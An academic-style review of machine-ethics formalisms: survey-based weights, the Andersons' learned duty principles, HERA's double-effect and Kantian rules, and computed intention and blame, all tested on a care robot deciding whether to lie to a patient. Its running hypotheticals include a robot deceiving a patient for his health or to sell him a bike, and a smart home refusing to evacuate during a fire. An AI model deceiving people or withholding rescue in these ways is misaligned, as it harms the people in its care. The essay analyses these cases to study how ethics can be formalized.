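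The components also interacted, as the average ratings for the school story show:

| Driver | Breaks the rule | Obeys the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.87 | 4.67 | 1.80 |
| Caring parent | 4.59 | 7.77 | 3.18 |

In a weighted sum, obeying the rule would add the same amount whoever was driving. In the experiment, it added much more for the caring parent. A good outcome likewise helped good drivers more than bad ones. The results therefore support the idea that people consider all three components, but are evidence against combining them with the 2022 formula.

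Pflanzer and colleagues also expected deontologists to put more weight on the deed, consequentialists on the outcome, and virtue ethicists on the driver. They found no such pattern and suggest that philosophers share the same basic intuitions about traffic. That may be right, but they classified only 37 participants as deontologists, so they could easily have missed a difference.

In a follow-up, *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) gave slightly adapted versions of the two stories to 457 ethicists, as either text or video clips. Those who watched the clips preferred drivers who obeyed the rules, by 4.94 to 3.28. Those who read the text preferred drivers who broke them, by 5.17 to 3.79. The researchers had not expected this and have no firm explanation, though they suggest that readers may have seen offences like passing a stop sign as breaches of mere convention.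 A designer who set the weights from the text group's answers would have to give obeying traffic rules a negative weight.

In a second study, 146 students watched immersive simulations and rated good drivers about 3 points above bad ones, but rule-followers only about 0.9 points above rule-breakers. By contrast, *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* reports that the deed was central when people judged drug misuse at work. The weights seem to vary with the subject and even with the medium, so it is hard to justify fixing them for a robot that will face many kinds of situations.

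Acceptability also differs from duty. A rating of 7.77 does not show whether participants thought stopping at the light was required, allowed or admirable. The deed in these stories was obeying a traffic law, which many people would not consider as serious a duty as keeping a promise. Even if nearly everyone approved of a lie, that would not prove that the duty of honesty had been overridden. Designers can learn from surveys which features people respond to and which decisions would outrage them, but they still need an argument that those responses are right.

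We can learn even less about intention from the traffic experiments. In the school story, the caring parent and the abusive parent differ in character, but both want to get the child to school. The large Agent effect therefore does not measure how much weight people give to an agent's aim in a particular act.

### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

The Andersons also rely on human judgement, but they ask ethicists instead of the public and do not ask for weights. Their approach follows Ross, who treated the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics. In their medical cases, each action gets a score from −2 to +2 on each relevant duty. A positive score means the action satisfies the duty, a negative score means it violates the duty, and 0 means it does neither. The list of an action's scores is called its duty vector.

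Hooker and Kim describe one of these cases in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. A patient refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and a care system must decide whether to notify an overseer. On the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy, in that order, notifying scores (0, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). The Andersons take the correct answer, not to notify, from two biomedical ethicists.

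*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) explains how a program learns from such cases. The program subtracts one action's vector from the other's and looks for sets of lower bounds on the differences. Under this rule, an action is preferable if its differences meet every bound in at least one set. Every bound starts at its lowest possible value (here −4), so every action initially counts as preferable to every other. The program then raises bounds until the rule excludes every preference that the ethicists reject but still covers every one that they accept.

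The table below adds two invented cases to the Andersons' original one.

| Effect of skipping the medicine | Notify | Don't notify | Difference | Ethicists' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight discomfort | (0, 1, −2) | (0, −1, 2) | (0, 2, −4) | don't notify |
| Serious harm | (1, 1, −2) | (−1, −1, 2) | (2, 2, −4) | notify |
| Mild harm | (0, 1, −2) | (−1, −1, 2) | (1, 2, −4) | notify |

Suppose the program has been given only the discomfort and serious-harm cases. One rule that fits them is to prefer an action if it scores at least 1 point better on avoiding harm, or if it scores no more than 1 point worse on avoiding harm and no more than 3 points worse on autonomy. The first condition covers notifying when the harm is serious, and the second covers staying silent when only comfort is at stake.

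In the mild-harm case, this rule contradicts itself. Notifying is 1 point better on avoiding harm, so the first half prefers it. Not notifying is only 1 point worse on avoiding harm and 4 points better on autonomy, so the second half prefers that. Once the ethicists choose to notify, the program can repair the rule by raising one bound from −1 to 0:

Prefer an action if (avoiding harm ≥ 1), or if (avoiding harm ≥ 0 and autonomy ≥ −3).

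The rule now fits all three cases. It never ranks an action higher if that action does worse on avoiding harm, however much better it does on autonomy. A plain sum of the scores lacks this protection, and it gives both options 0 in the serious-harm case and ranks silence higher in the mild-harm case. Suitable weights would get these three cases right, but the lower bounds make it explicit that gains on one duty cannot offset some losses on another.

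The Andersons' system learned from a fuller set of cases that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or seriously fail to benefit the patient. A principle like this is easier to read and dispute than a numerical weight such as 0.3.

Liao and colleagues apply the method to an eldercare robot with six possible actions and seven duties, including honouring commitments, respecting autonomy and staying ready for work. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medication. A decision tree built from an ethicist's examples uses these facts to give each action a duty vector. The learned principle then ranks the actions, and the robot performs the top one.

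Because the vectors depend on the situation, the robot can have conditional duties. For example, reminding the patient about medicine can satisfy a duty when the medicine is due but not at other times. The robot can also have a duty to act, since doing nothing useful can rank below helping. However, the principle only compares the available options, so if all of them are terrible, the robot still performs the highest-ranked one, and the ranking alone does not show that the action is wrong.

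The vectors also leave out the robot's purpose, since none of the seven duties concerns it and none of the ten facts records it. If lying were one of the robot's actions, lying to Mr Smith for his health and lying to sell him a bike would get the same vector in the same situation. A designer could add a duty not to exploit patients, but the decision tree would then need information about the robot's aims.

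### Hooker and Kim's objections

Hooker and Kim mainly object that the system rests on intuition. They point out that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found that morally irrelevant cues can change people's intuitions. In a 2011 paper that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons answer that ethicists have an "expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". Hooker and Kim reply that professionals' intuitions are not much different from anyone else's, but they concede in a footnote that the review they cite compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and did not test their intuitions directly.

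The traffic experiment from 2026 is more direct evidence, and it supports Hooker and Kim. The ethicists' preference for obeying or breaking a rule reversed between text and video. The format should be irrelevant, so its influence should worry anyone using their verdicts as training data. The Andersons train only on cases where ethicists agree, which makes the result less damaging to them than it might seem, but a group can agree because its members have all read the same kind of description.

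The Andersons think machines should not be allowed to make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. For example, while a care robot waits for a consensus on whether to notify the overseer, the overseer is not notified. The Andersons' restriction makes more sense as advice about where to deploy robots than as an instruction to a robot already at work.

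Hooker and Kim also criticise the scores for autonomy, because the value of a person's autonomy would have to depend on how many people profit from violating it. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which raises its share price and benefits ten thousand people. If each of them gains one unit of good, they argue, the system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to stop the company, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder.

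This is a good objection to adding up scores, but it applies less well to the principle that Liao and colleagues describe. If every set of bounds limits violations of autonomy strictly enough, the false testimony can't become preferable, however many shareholders it makes happy. The risk is instead that the training cases include nothing similar, so the program never learns to set that limit.

Finally, Hooker and Kim deny that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy at all. Even if the patient does not want the overseer to know, notification by itself does not stop him from doing anything he plans to do. They base this on their own account of autonomy, which tests an agent's reasons for acting. Whether or not that account is right, the dispute shows that the −2 was already a moral judgement, so human opinion enters the system when someone scores the duties, before any ethicist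 chooses between the actions.

### One good aim and one bad aim

The ADC model at least scores intention separately, but with only one value. Suppose Mr Smith's robot tells him the junkyard story for two reasons, to make him healthier and to sell him its manufacturer's exercise bike. Let the health aim score +1 and the sales aim −1. The program takes a single intention value, and there are several simple ways to get one.

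| Method | Result | Same value as a robot that |
|---|---|---|
| Add or average the two scores | 0 | has no morally relevant aim |
| Take the lower score | −1 | only wants to sell the bike |
| Take the higher score | +1 | only wants Mr Smith to be healthy |

Adding the intention scores gives a robot that both cares for and exploits its patient the same score as one that is reciting a script. With −1 for the lie and +2 for the patient's improved health, the unweighted ADC total is 1 for both. Taking the higher intention score is worse, since a manufacturer could excuse any sales trick by giving the robot a kind aim as well. Taking the lower score is the most defensible method if there is a strict duty never to deceive people for profit. But it ignores the robot's attempt to fulfil its duty of beneficence, so a supervisor who saw only the intention score of −1 might wrongly conclude that the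 robot had stopped looking after the patient.

The difference affects what should happen next. If the robot was acting only for Mr Smith's health, it may owe him the truth and perhaps an apology. If it was also trying to sell him something, the manufacturer may owe him a refund, and someone should remove the sales goal from the software. An intention value of 0 gives no reason to do either.

A programmer could encode both scores in one number, for example by multiplying the health score by 10 and adding the sales score. The mixed case becomes 10 − 1 = 9, from which a program can recover both scores. But 9 does not measure how good the intention is. If the ADC formula multiplied this number by a weight and added it to the other components, the formula would treat the health aim as ten times as important as the sales aim for no moral reason.

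Two separate scores would avoid this, provided the program also stored which aim each score belonged to. Without that information, +1 and −1 could equally describe a robot that wants to cheer Mr Smith up and frighten his neighbour. Once the program has a list of the outcomes the robot is aiming at, it can check a duty such as "do not deceive anyone for profit" against that list. The robot has broken that duty if it lied and the sale is on the list, whatever other aims are listed.

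## Listing what each action is meant to achieve

The HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) software library, which Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel applied to Mr Smith's robot, stores a list of intended outcomes for every action. This list, the action's intention set, replaces an intention score. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, had already modelled intentions as sets of consequences so that a program could recognise unintended side effects. HERA combines its intention sets with a record of what causes what, so it can work out whether the robot is using a harm as a means.

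### The parts of a causal agency model

Lindner and colleagues describe each situation in a causal agency model, which has six parts. The table shows each part for the lie about the junkyard. Anything without a stated value counts as 0.

| Part | What it contains | The lying robot |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | the available actions | lie, refrain |
| *C* | possible consequences, each true or false | false belief, motivated, exercises, healthy |
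| *F* | an equation for each consequence | false belief := lie; motivated := false belief; exercises := motivated; healthy := exercises |
| *I* | an intention set for each action | for lying: {lie, healthy} |
| *u* | utilities of actions and consequences | false belief −1, healthy +5, not healthy −5 |
| *W* | the options, each with exactly one action | lie, or refrain |

The sign := means that the outcome on the left happens exactly when the condition on the right holds. The equations must not form a loop, so once the robot chooses an action, the program can calculate every outcome in order. All four outcomes happen if the robot lies, and none happen if it refrains.

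An intention set must contain the action itself, since the robot performs it on purpose. It may not contain both an outcome and its opposite, and the action must have some causal influence on every outcome in it. A modeller therefore cannot list world peace as an aim of lying to Mr Smith. In this model, the set contains only the action and the robot's goal. It leaves out Mr Smith's false belief, although the robot's plan depends on it, because the program finds the means from the equations.

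It does so with a "but-for" test. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To test whether the false belief causes Mr Smith's good health, the program sets "false belief" to false, leaves the lie in place, and recalculates everything that follows. Mr Smith now has no motivation, doesn't exercise and is not healthy, so the false belief is a cause of his health. His health is not a cause of the false belief, because setting "healthy" to false leaves the belief unchanged.

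### Double effect in five formulas

Lindner and colleagues turn the principle of double effect into five conditions, and an action is permissible only if it meets all of them. In the formulas, *a* is the action, and *c* and *d* stand for any outcomes it causes, directly or indirectly. *I*(*c*) means that *c* is in the action's intention set, and *c* ⇝ *d* means that *c* is a but-for cause of *d*. The last two columns apply the conditions to the lie, first with the −1 assigned to the false belief and then to the lie itself.

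| Formula | In words | False belief −1 | Lie −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *u*(*a*) ≥ 0 | The act itself is good or neutral. | met | broken |
| 2. For every *c*, if *I*(*c*) then *u*(*c*) ≥ 0 | The agent intends nothing bad. | met | met |
| 3. For some *c*, *I*(*c*) and *u*(*c*) > 0 | The agent intends something good. | met | met |
| 4. There are no *c* and *d* with *c* ⇝ *d*, *u*(*c*) < 0 and *u*(*d*) > 0 | Nothing bad is a means to something good. | broken | met |
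| 5. The sum of *u*(*c*) over all *c* is above 0 | The good effects outweigh the bad ones. | met (−1 + 5 = 4) | met (5) |

The first condition repeats the rule about action values. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) describe the fifth as a weaker version of utilitarianism, since the action must do more good than harm but need not be the best one available.

HERA's utilitarian principle permits the lie because lying gives a total utility of 4, while refraining leaves Mr Smith unhealthy and gives −5. Double effect forbids the lie because Mr Smith's health depends on his false belief, which is bad. The fourth condition uses only the signs of the two utilities, so the lie would still be impermissible if his health were worth 5,000. Lindner and colleagues' version of double effect therefore bans bad means absolutely, and the sizes of the utilities matter only in the fifth condition.

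They describe the −1 on the false belief as a consequentialist's way of modelling the case, and the −1 on the lie as a deontologist's. If the modeller moves the −1 to the lie and makes the false belief neutral, the lie is still impermissible, but now because the act itself is bad. The utilitarian total rises to 5, because HERA's utilitarian principle adds up only the values of the consequences. The two models give different verdicts if Mr Smith sees through the story but is so amused that he exercises anyway. There is then no false belief, so telling him the story is permissible under the first model but still impermissible under the second. Someone who thinks that lying breaks an implicit promise to speak truthfully should prefer the second model.

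Because the program checks each condition separately, it can also explain its verdict. IMMANUEL, the researchers' prototype robot, can tell a user not to lie because "doing so would mean to utilize a bad means". In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney added a way to find sufficient reasons, the smallest groups of facts that settle a verdict on their own. In the first model of the lie, one such group contains the facts that the false belief is bad, that health is good, and that the belief causes the health. This is more informative than "lying is bad", but it still assumes that the false belief is bad.

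### What the intention set adds

The fourth condition forbids the lie without referring to the intention set, so the lie told to sell an exercise bike breaks it too, provided that Mr Smith still gets healthier by believing the story. However, the program records different broken conditions for the two lies. If the sale is the robot's only aim and has a utility of 0, the sales lie also breaks the third condition, because the robot intends nothing good. If the modeller gives the sale a negative value, the lie breaks the second condition as well. A supervisor could see from this record that only one of the two robots was trying to help.

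Intentions can change the verdict when no harm is a means. Suppose a care robot begs Frank to go for a walk, which will make him fitter (+5) but let a burglar rob his empty house (−2). If the robot's intention set contains his fitness, begging is permissible, because the theft is a side effect (Frank would get fitter without it) and the total is 3. If the set contains the theft instead, begging breaks the second and third conditions, even though the act, the equations and the results are the same.

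Later versions of these models also include background facts, such as whether the robot owes somebody money, so the equations can make the moral quality of an act depend on the circumstances. Handing over fifty euros can then cause a good outcome when it settles a debt and a bad one when it bribes a corrupt official. The program can therefore permit the repayment and forbid the bribe, which is part of what a conditional duty requires. But double effect only sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, so it cannot make repaying the debt obligatory.

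The formalization of double effect also handles inaction poorly. In HERA, Lindner and colleagues separate causing harm from letting it happen by treating refraining as an action that never causes anything. Taken literally, the formulas would forbid refraining, because a robot that refrains intends no good outcome and has a total of 0. The researchers' table of results lists double effect as "not applicable" to refraining, while their discussion of the lie calls refraining permissible. Either answer is sensible, since the traditional principle concerns acts with both a good and a bad effect, but a programmer would need to add an exception to the code.

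### The smart home that would not evacuate

An unintended result in a later system shows how much depends on which outcomes the modeller gives a negative utility. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home running Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. There is a fire, it is dark, and the home can turn on the lights and start an evacuation. People can leave only if they can see. The modellers gave people's safety a utility of 10 and the lights being on a utility of −1, because lighting uses resources.

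Dennis and Fisher expected the home to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but double effect forbade it because the lights being on was slightly bad and was a means to getting people out. Their model also lists the lights being on as an intended outcome of switching them on, which breaks the second condition too. They had not foreseen the problem, and they doubt that members of the public asked to approve the model would have spotted it. They use the case to argue that developers should test such systems on specific scenarios, even after the people affected have approved the values.

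The researchers could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights are then neutral, and their electricity use is a side effect, since it does not help anybody to see.

This is a reasonable repair, but the same repair would permit the lie to Mr Smith. A designer could give his false belief a utility of 0 and add a new outcome, "trust betrayed", with a utility of −1 and the equation

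trust betrayed := false belief.

If the program sets "trust betrayed" to false, Mr Smith still believes the story, exercises and gets healthy. The betrayal is therefore a side effect, the total is still 4, and the lie meets all five conditions. The formulas treat a betrayed patient the same way as a wasted unit of electricity.

In the same way, double effect can permit a surgeon to kill one patient to save five. Suppose that removing the organs causes both the patient's death (−1) and the survival of the five (+5), and that the operation and the removal are neutral. If the patient somehow survived without his organs, the five would still have them, so his death is not a but-for cause of their survival, and double effect permits the operation. This is the problem of closeness again. A modeller can avoid it here by giving the loss of the organs a negative value, but will probably notice the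 problem only because the verdict is obviously wrong. Lindner and Möllney accept the general point that a moral judgment depends on how someone models the situation as well as on the principle.

The but-for test causes a separate problem when a harm would have happened anyway. In one of Lindner and colleagues' cases, an overloaded boat will sink with four people on board unless the crew throw the biggest one into the sea, which would save the other three. He will die either way, so the program does not count his death as a consequence of throwing him overboard, and double effect permits the act. This reasoning is suspect because it implies that the crew did not cause his death, although some people would accept the verdict because he has nothing to lose. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, acknowledge the same limitation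 with the example of someone who shoots a man already dying of poison. HERA's models use this simple definition of causation, although more elaborate ones exist.

### Using people and benefiting them

Under double effect, it matters whether a harm is a means, but not who suffers it and who benefits. Kant's second formulation of the categorical imperative, often called the formula of humanity, does concern particular people. It forbids treating anyone, oneself included, merely as a means and not also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen added a version of this rule to HERA. They say they aim only for an interpretation precise enough for a machine to apply, not for the correct interpretation of Kant.

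Their "Kantian causal agency models" have no utilities. Instead, each model lists the people involved and records whether each action or outcome affects each person positively, negatively or not at all. A set of goals for each action plays the role of the intention set. The rule depends on two definitions:

- An action treats a person as an *end* if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none of its goals affects them negatively.
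- An action treats a person as a *means* if the action, or something it causes, affects that person and is a cause of one of the goals.

An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. This rule applies whether the means help or harm a person, which leads to some surprising results.

In one case, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Alice's happiness is a means to Celia's, but not one of Bob's goals. Bob is therefore using Alice merely as a means, so the rule forbids the gift, although nobody is worse off. If the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the rule permits the gift. HERA's utilitarian and double-effect principles would permit it either way.

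Lindner and Bentzen accept that the rule is demanding. Someone who takes a taxi has to include the driver's earnings among their goals, and someone who fights off a murderer has to aim at some benefit for the murderer, such as keeping him out of jail. It seems excessive to call an ordinary taxi ride wrong because the passenger never thought about the driver's income. A more plausible rule might require only that the driver agreed to the arrangement, but the models do not record agreement.

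On their second, still broader reading of "means", an action treats a person as a means if the action or anything it causes affects that person at all, whether or not this contributes to a goal. The two readings can therefore differ on side effects. When a bystander diverts a tram from five people to one, the first reading permits it because the death of the one does not help to save the five. The second forbids it because the diversion affects the one person and no goal benefits him. Lindner and Bentzen think the first reading is closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone, but they leave the choice to the modeller. The verdict can thus depend on a software setting even after a designer has chosen Kant's rule and settled all the facts.

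### Suicide, amputation and the lie

Kant held that suicide is wrong because it treats oneself merely as a means. In Lindner and Bentzen's model, Bob is in severe pain, the action affects him, and its goal is his death. They argue that death cannot affect Bob positively because it destroys him. The action therefore treats him as a means but not as an end, and the rule forbids it.

They then change the action to amputating a leg and the goal to survival. Amputation affects Bob negatively, but he benefits from surviving, so the rule permits the amputation. Here the rule is more lenient than HERA's version of double effect, which never allows a bad means. The rule also matches what most people think about surgery.

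The comparison depends heavily on how the modeller describes the goal. In the story, Bob wants relief from pain, but his goal in the model is death. If the modeller listed relief as the goal and recorded it as a benefit to him, the rule would permit the suicide. Lindner and Bentzen could reply that a person who no longer exists cannot enjoy relief. That may be right, but it is a philosophical claim about death that the modeller has to settle before the program runs. The interpretation of Kant is also uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, it is hard to see how, on his view, a person who violates duties like the one against suicide treats herself merely as a means.

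Kant's example of a false promise works better. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping it forever. Both the borrowing and the goal affect Alice negatively, so Bob treats her as a means and not as an end.

Under Lindner and Bentzen's definitions, the rule permits the robot's lie to Mr Smith, although they do not apply it to his case themselves. The lie gives him a false belief, which is a means to his health. But his health is also the goal, and the lie treats him as an end as well because the definition of an end requires only that a person benefit from the goal. This is an odd result for a rule taken from Kant, who placed honesty among the strict duties. Kant objected to the false promise because its victim could not possibly agree to being treated that way, and neither could Mr Smith.

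The rule distinguishes between the two lies. If the robot's only goal is to sell an exercise bike, and the sale itself does not benefit Mr Smith, the lie treats him merely as a means and is impermissible. The manufacturer could avoid this verdict by adding Mr Smith's health to the list of goals. The lie would then be permissible unless the modeller also recorded the sale as bad for him.

### Helping others and neglecting one's talents

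Neither reading of "means" produces a duty to help. In Lindner and Bentzen's example, Alice is drowning and Bob can either rescue her or refrain. Refraining does not use her for anything, so the rule permits both actions. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle": among the permissible actions, the agent should choose one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice benefits one person and refraining benefits nobody, so Bob has to rescue her.

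This gives HERA a duty to act, which a list of forbidden actions could not. But the principle counts people and ignores how much each gains. If Bob could instead entertain two strangers with a joke, the principle would require him to do that and let Alice drown. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible further requirement, to prevent as many people as possible from being negatively affected. That requirement would favour the rescue here, but a designer would need to decide which requirement takes priority. The principle also requires the robot to help as many people as it can every time it acts, whereas Kant's wide duty of beneficence leaves people some choice about when and how to help.

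The system cannot handle one of Kant's examples. Bob could become a great artist, but he would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Kant thought that people have a duty to develop their talents. In the model, though, the rule permits both options because laziness uses nobody as a means, and the meritorious principle does not rank one above the other because each has a goal that benefits exactly one person, Bob.

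Lindner and Bentzen could have forced the right answer by adding an audience that would enjoy Bob's art. They chose not to because Kant regarded this as a duty to oneself, so the program would have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. They also say they do not know what advancing humanity would consist of, beyond making people happy. Their restraint is admirable, and it reveals a real gap in the model. A duty to develop one's abilities concerns how a person spends their life, and a model of one choice, with a plus or minus for each person affected, captures very little of that.

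HERA's principles can also conflict over ordinary decisions. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a home deciding whether to turn on a video game for a child just before Christmas. The game is bad for the child but keeps the child quiet. The utilitarian choice is to turn it on, because the mother can then watch her favourite show. The Kantian choice is to turn it on and also remind her to wrap the presents, which benefits the child. Double effect favours doing nothing, since both other options use a bad effect to obtain a good one. In 2016, Bentzen proposed that designers choose principles by context, with stricter ones for most civilian robots and double effect for those in disasters or war, but he acknowledged that it is difficult to say exactly where one context ends and another begins.

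### Who writes the list

All of these verdicts depend on a model that someone has to write by hand. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that a HERA agent cannot revise its causal model when it learns something new or enters a new environment. Lindner and colleagues also call the need to build models by hand a limitation, and offer a partial remedy for the utilities. The robot starts with several models with different utilities, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities when it sees people praise or punish something.

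The robot in their example does not know whether baking a cake or killing three people is good, and at first it gives each possibility the same probability. They assume people are four times as likely to punish something bad as something that isn't bad. After the robot sees somebody punished for a death, the probability that deaths are good falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and so does its confidence that double effect permits the killing. In the same way, a care robot could learn that people disapprove of false beliefs. But this method doesn't update the causal equations or the intention sets, and the researchers leave uncertainty about those to future work.

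The intention sets are particularly easy to manipulate. A designer who wants the robot to help the burglar can delete the theft from the set and add Frank's fitness, and double effect then permits the robot to beg him to go out. Under the second reading of Kant's rule, adding a goal that benefits some people and harms nobody can never make a permissible action impermissible, so a designer has an incentive to list as many such goals as possible. The robot's action stays the same throughout. The rule that an action must influence every outcome in its set does not prevent this manipulation, because the walk does make Frank fitter.

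A designer could copy the intention set from the robot's planning software, which already stores the goal the robot is working towards, so that the list's accuracy would not depend on the modeller's honesty. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) goes further and defines an agent's intention in terms of its beliefs and preferences.

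Each action in a HERA model also has only one intention set. If the robot might lie to Mr Smith for his health on Monday and to sell him a bike on Tuesday, the modeller needs either two models or two actions called "lie". Mixed motives are easier to represent because one set can hold both aims. If the robot intends both his health and the sale, the set is {lie, healthy, sale}. If the sale has a negative value, the program can report that this aim violates the second condition while still recording the aim of helping Mr Smith.

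But the set doesn't show which aim mattered more. The robot may have lied mainly for the sake of Mr Smith's health and sold him a bike as an afterthought, or it may not have motivated him at all without the prospect of a sale. The set is the same in both cases, though the difference would probably matter to his family.

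## Inferring intention from an agent's beliefs and preferences

A list of a robot's aims is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead infer an agent's intentions from its beliefs and preferences. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. On this view, the care robot intends Mr Smith's health if it would have kept quiet about the junkyard had he been going to get healthy anyway.

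### Would it have acted anyway?

The definition requires a set of causal models, a probability for each model, and a utility for every complete outcome. The models resemble HERA's equations, and the probabilities represent the agent's uncertainty about which model is right. Unlike HERA's utilities, these measure how much the agent itself wants each outcome, so a murderer's utility for a death can be high where a moral score would be very low. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also assume that the agent maximises expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

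Let *a* be the act, *a*′ an alternative and *O* a set of outcomes. The agent intends to affect *O* if *O* belongs to some set *O*′ for which

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with *O*′ fixed as *a* would leave it)

holds for at least one alternative, and no smaller part of *O*′ passes the same test. In other words, if the agent got everything in *O*′ for free, some other act would be at least as good.

In one of their examples, Louis will inherit if his cousin Rufus dies, so he plants a bomb where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and going to jail is worth −200. If Louis is sure the bomb will kill both Rufus and Sibella and puts the chance of jail at 10%, planting it is worth 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80. The table shows what not planting it would be worth if some of the deaths were going to happen anyway. In the last column, Louis wants both people dead and values each death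 at 50, so planting is still worth 80.

| Deaths that would happen anyway | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the middle column, fixing Rufus's death alone lifts the alternative above 80, so Louis intends that death. Fixing both deaths also gives 100, but Sibella's death adds nothing, so the rule about smaller sets excludes it as a side effect. In the last column, neither death is enough alone, but the two together are, so he intends both. A simpler test that fixed one outcome at a time would imply that he intended neither, because he would still have planted the bomb for the sake of the other.

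The same arithmetic applies to a robot that lies to Mr Smith both for his health and to sell him a bike. Suppose the lie itself has a utility of −2. If the robot values his health at 5 and the sale at 1, lying has a total utility of 4, whereas refraining would have a utility of 5 if his health were secured anyway. The robot therefore intends his health, and the sale is a by-product. If it values each at 3, it intends both. It also intends both if it values each at 1.5, but then it would not have lied for his health alone, because 1.5 is not enough to offset the −2. His family could learn this from the utilities but not from the list of aims.

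A second step goes from what an agent intends to affect to what it intends to bring about. The agent intends the result it likes best among those it thinks possible. A doctor who performs a risky lung operation therefore intends to cure the patient, even if the patient dies.

Computed intentions still depend on which variables the modeller chooses, so the problem of closeness still arises. In the loop variant of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops short of the five only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if it has only a variable for his death, the same person intends to kill him.

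What an agent intends also depends on which alternatives are considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Both answers seem right, but a program needs a way to determine which comparison its user means.

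### Blame by degrees

The same models also give a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. For a bad outcome, the program first calculates δ, the amount by which the act made that outcome more likely than an alternative would have (or 0 if it didn't). It then reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blame = δ × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. *N* must be larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger *N* makes cost count for less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective.

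Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever cannot save five of them, but it cuts the sixth person's risk of death from 1 to 0.2. An agent who does nothing has no blame for the five deaths. If pulling the lever has no cost, the agent's blameworthiness for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If pulling it would injure the agent at a cost of 5 and *N* is 20, that blameworthiness falls to 0.8 × 15/20 = 0.6.

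Blame and intention can each occur without the other. In the ordinary trolley case, the bystander who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the one death, if costs are ignored, but does not intend it. In a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons a man, unaware that someone called Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot the man. If Black is certain to succeed in the model, Jones intends the death but his blameworthiness for it is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and point out that nobody could really be certain that Black would succeed. A deontologist should still object, because the duty not to murder applies even when the victim would have died anyway. A machine that enforces this duty should check the act and the intention rather than rely on the degree of blame.

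Degrees of blame are more useful for duties of care. A drunk driver may sincerely believe an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who never read the warnings may believe a drug is safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have assigned. A care robot could likewise be blameworthy for failing to check Mr Smith's allergies, even though it did not intend to harm him.

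### Two cars and a dog

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) represents intention directly in a logic called the "deontic cognitive event calculus". The logic has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do, each tied to a time. Using one of its rules, the program infers that an agent intends to bring something about if the agent believes it is in a certain situation, believes it ought to bring that thing about there, and really ought to.

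The logic was tested on two trolley cases. The program starts with the obligation to keep two people on the track alive and infers the intention to save them. It then permits switching the trolley towards a third person but not pushing him in front of it. The checks took just over a second in total.

To decide whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. This works better than HERA's but-for test in the case of a surgeon who kills one patient to save five, because deleting the patient also deletes his organs. But if a medicine makes Mr Smith sick before it cures him, deleting Mr Smith also removes the cure, so the sickness counts as a means under this test and double effect forbids the treatment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is less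 intuitive when the two events share an object. This is a serious limitation for a care robot, because its patient is usually the one who both suffers and benefits.

In their best-known example, two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. The situation, the available actions and the utilities of the outcomes are the same for both, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. Under double effect, the first car's act is permissible and the second car's is not, because the second car intends a bad effect. A program given only the cars' actions and how good the results were cannot distinguish the two cases.

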